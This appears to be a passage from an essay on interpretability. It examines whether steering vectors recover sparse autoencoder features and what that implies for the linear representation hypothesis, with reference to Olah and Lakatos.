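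*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) derives a different test from the hypothesis. If a steering vector encodes a concept, decomposing it with a sparse autoencoder should recover that concept's dictionary feature more often than chance. The study covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The concepts came from a security benchmark and from AxBench, a benchmark for comparing methods of steering and detecting concepts (Wu, Arora et al., 2025).

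The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time (fewer than four concepts in 950). None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. With a dictionary of 16,000 features, a random ranking would succeed about 0.1% of the time. Some methods' vectors seemed to align with the dictionary, but mostly with features for formatting and syntax. The vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most and were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts.

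With rates this low, a lack of statistical power can't be the main explanation. But the prediction depends on several assumptions besides the hypothesis, and any of them could be wrong:

- The dictionary has a single feature for the concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) found that concepts are distributed across many features. If a concept's vector were an equal mix of 100 orthogonal dictionary vectors, its cosine with each would be only 0.1, and a formatting feature could easily rank higher.
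- The label identifies the right feature. Work by Arad and others, cited in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), concluded that dictionary features steer well if researchers select the right ones.
- The steering vector points along the concept's own direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that many different vectors can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour, so an effective vector need not be the one the model uses.

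Other evidence also suggests that the dictionary is at fault. *finding features in transformers contrastive directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models responded strongly to differences between average activations, such as English minus Mandarin, but had to be pushed much further along dictionary features or random directions before they responded. Recovery can still work in individual cases. In *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, two methods of breaking down a refusal vector found the same two dictionary features.

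Shukla's result is therefore strong evidence against the assumptions taken together, particularly the assumption that successful steering proves a vector matches a labelled feature, but weak evidence against linear representation itself. A useful control would apply the same procedure to a model in which researchers had planted concept vectors. If the procedure failed there too, the dictionary or its labels would be at fault.

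### A working frame

In the Anthropic note that dropped the requirement of one dimension per feature, Olah wrote that definitions should stay fluid in research and that imperfect theories can still be productive. The Othello work supports the second point, since Nanda suspected that a simpler linear representation lay beneath the non-linear result and found it in about two and a half days. Smith, too, thinks sparse autoencoders can be worthwhile even if the strong version of the hypothesis is false, but warns against treating the features they find as typical of everything a network does.

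For the first point, Olah cites *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, which is as much a warning about redefining terms as a defence of it. In the book, an imaginary class discusses the claim that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for every solid with flat faces. For a cube with a cubic hollow inside, the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some pupils respond by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube. Others study why the proof fails for it and arrive at a better theorem.

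Olah's revised hypothesis can still be falsified. It allows circles, which had been counterexamples, but still requires a feature's intensity to be represented by scaling, which the onion representations violate. Olah also argues that existing evidence from probes and steering, including the Othello exchange, applies to the revised hypothesis because each point on a circle still has its own direction. By the same reasoning, that evidence can't favour the new definition over the old one. Only experiments on scaling and on new combinations of features could do that.
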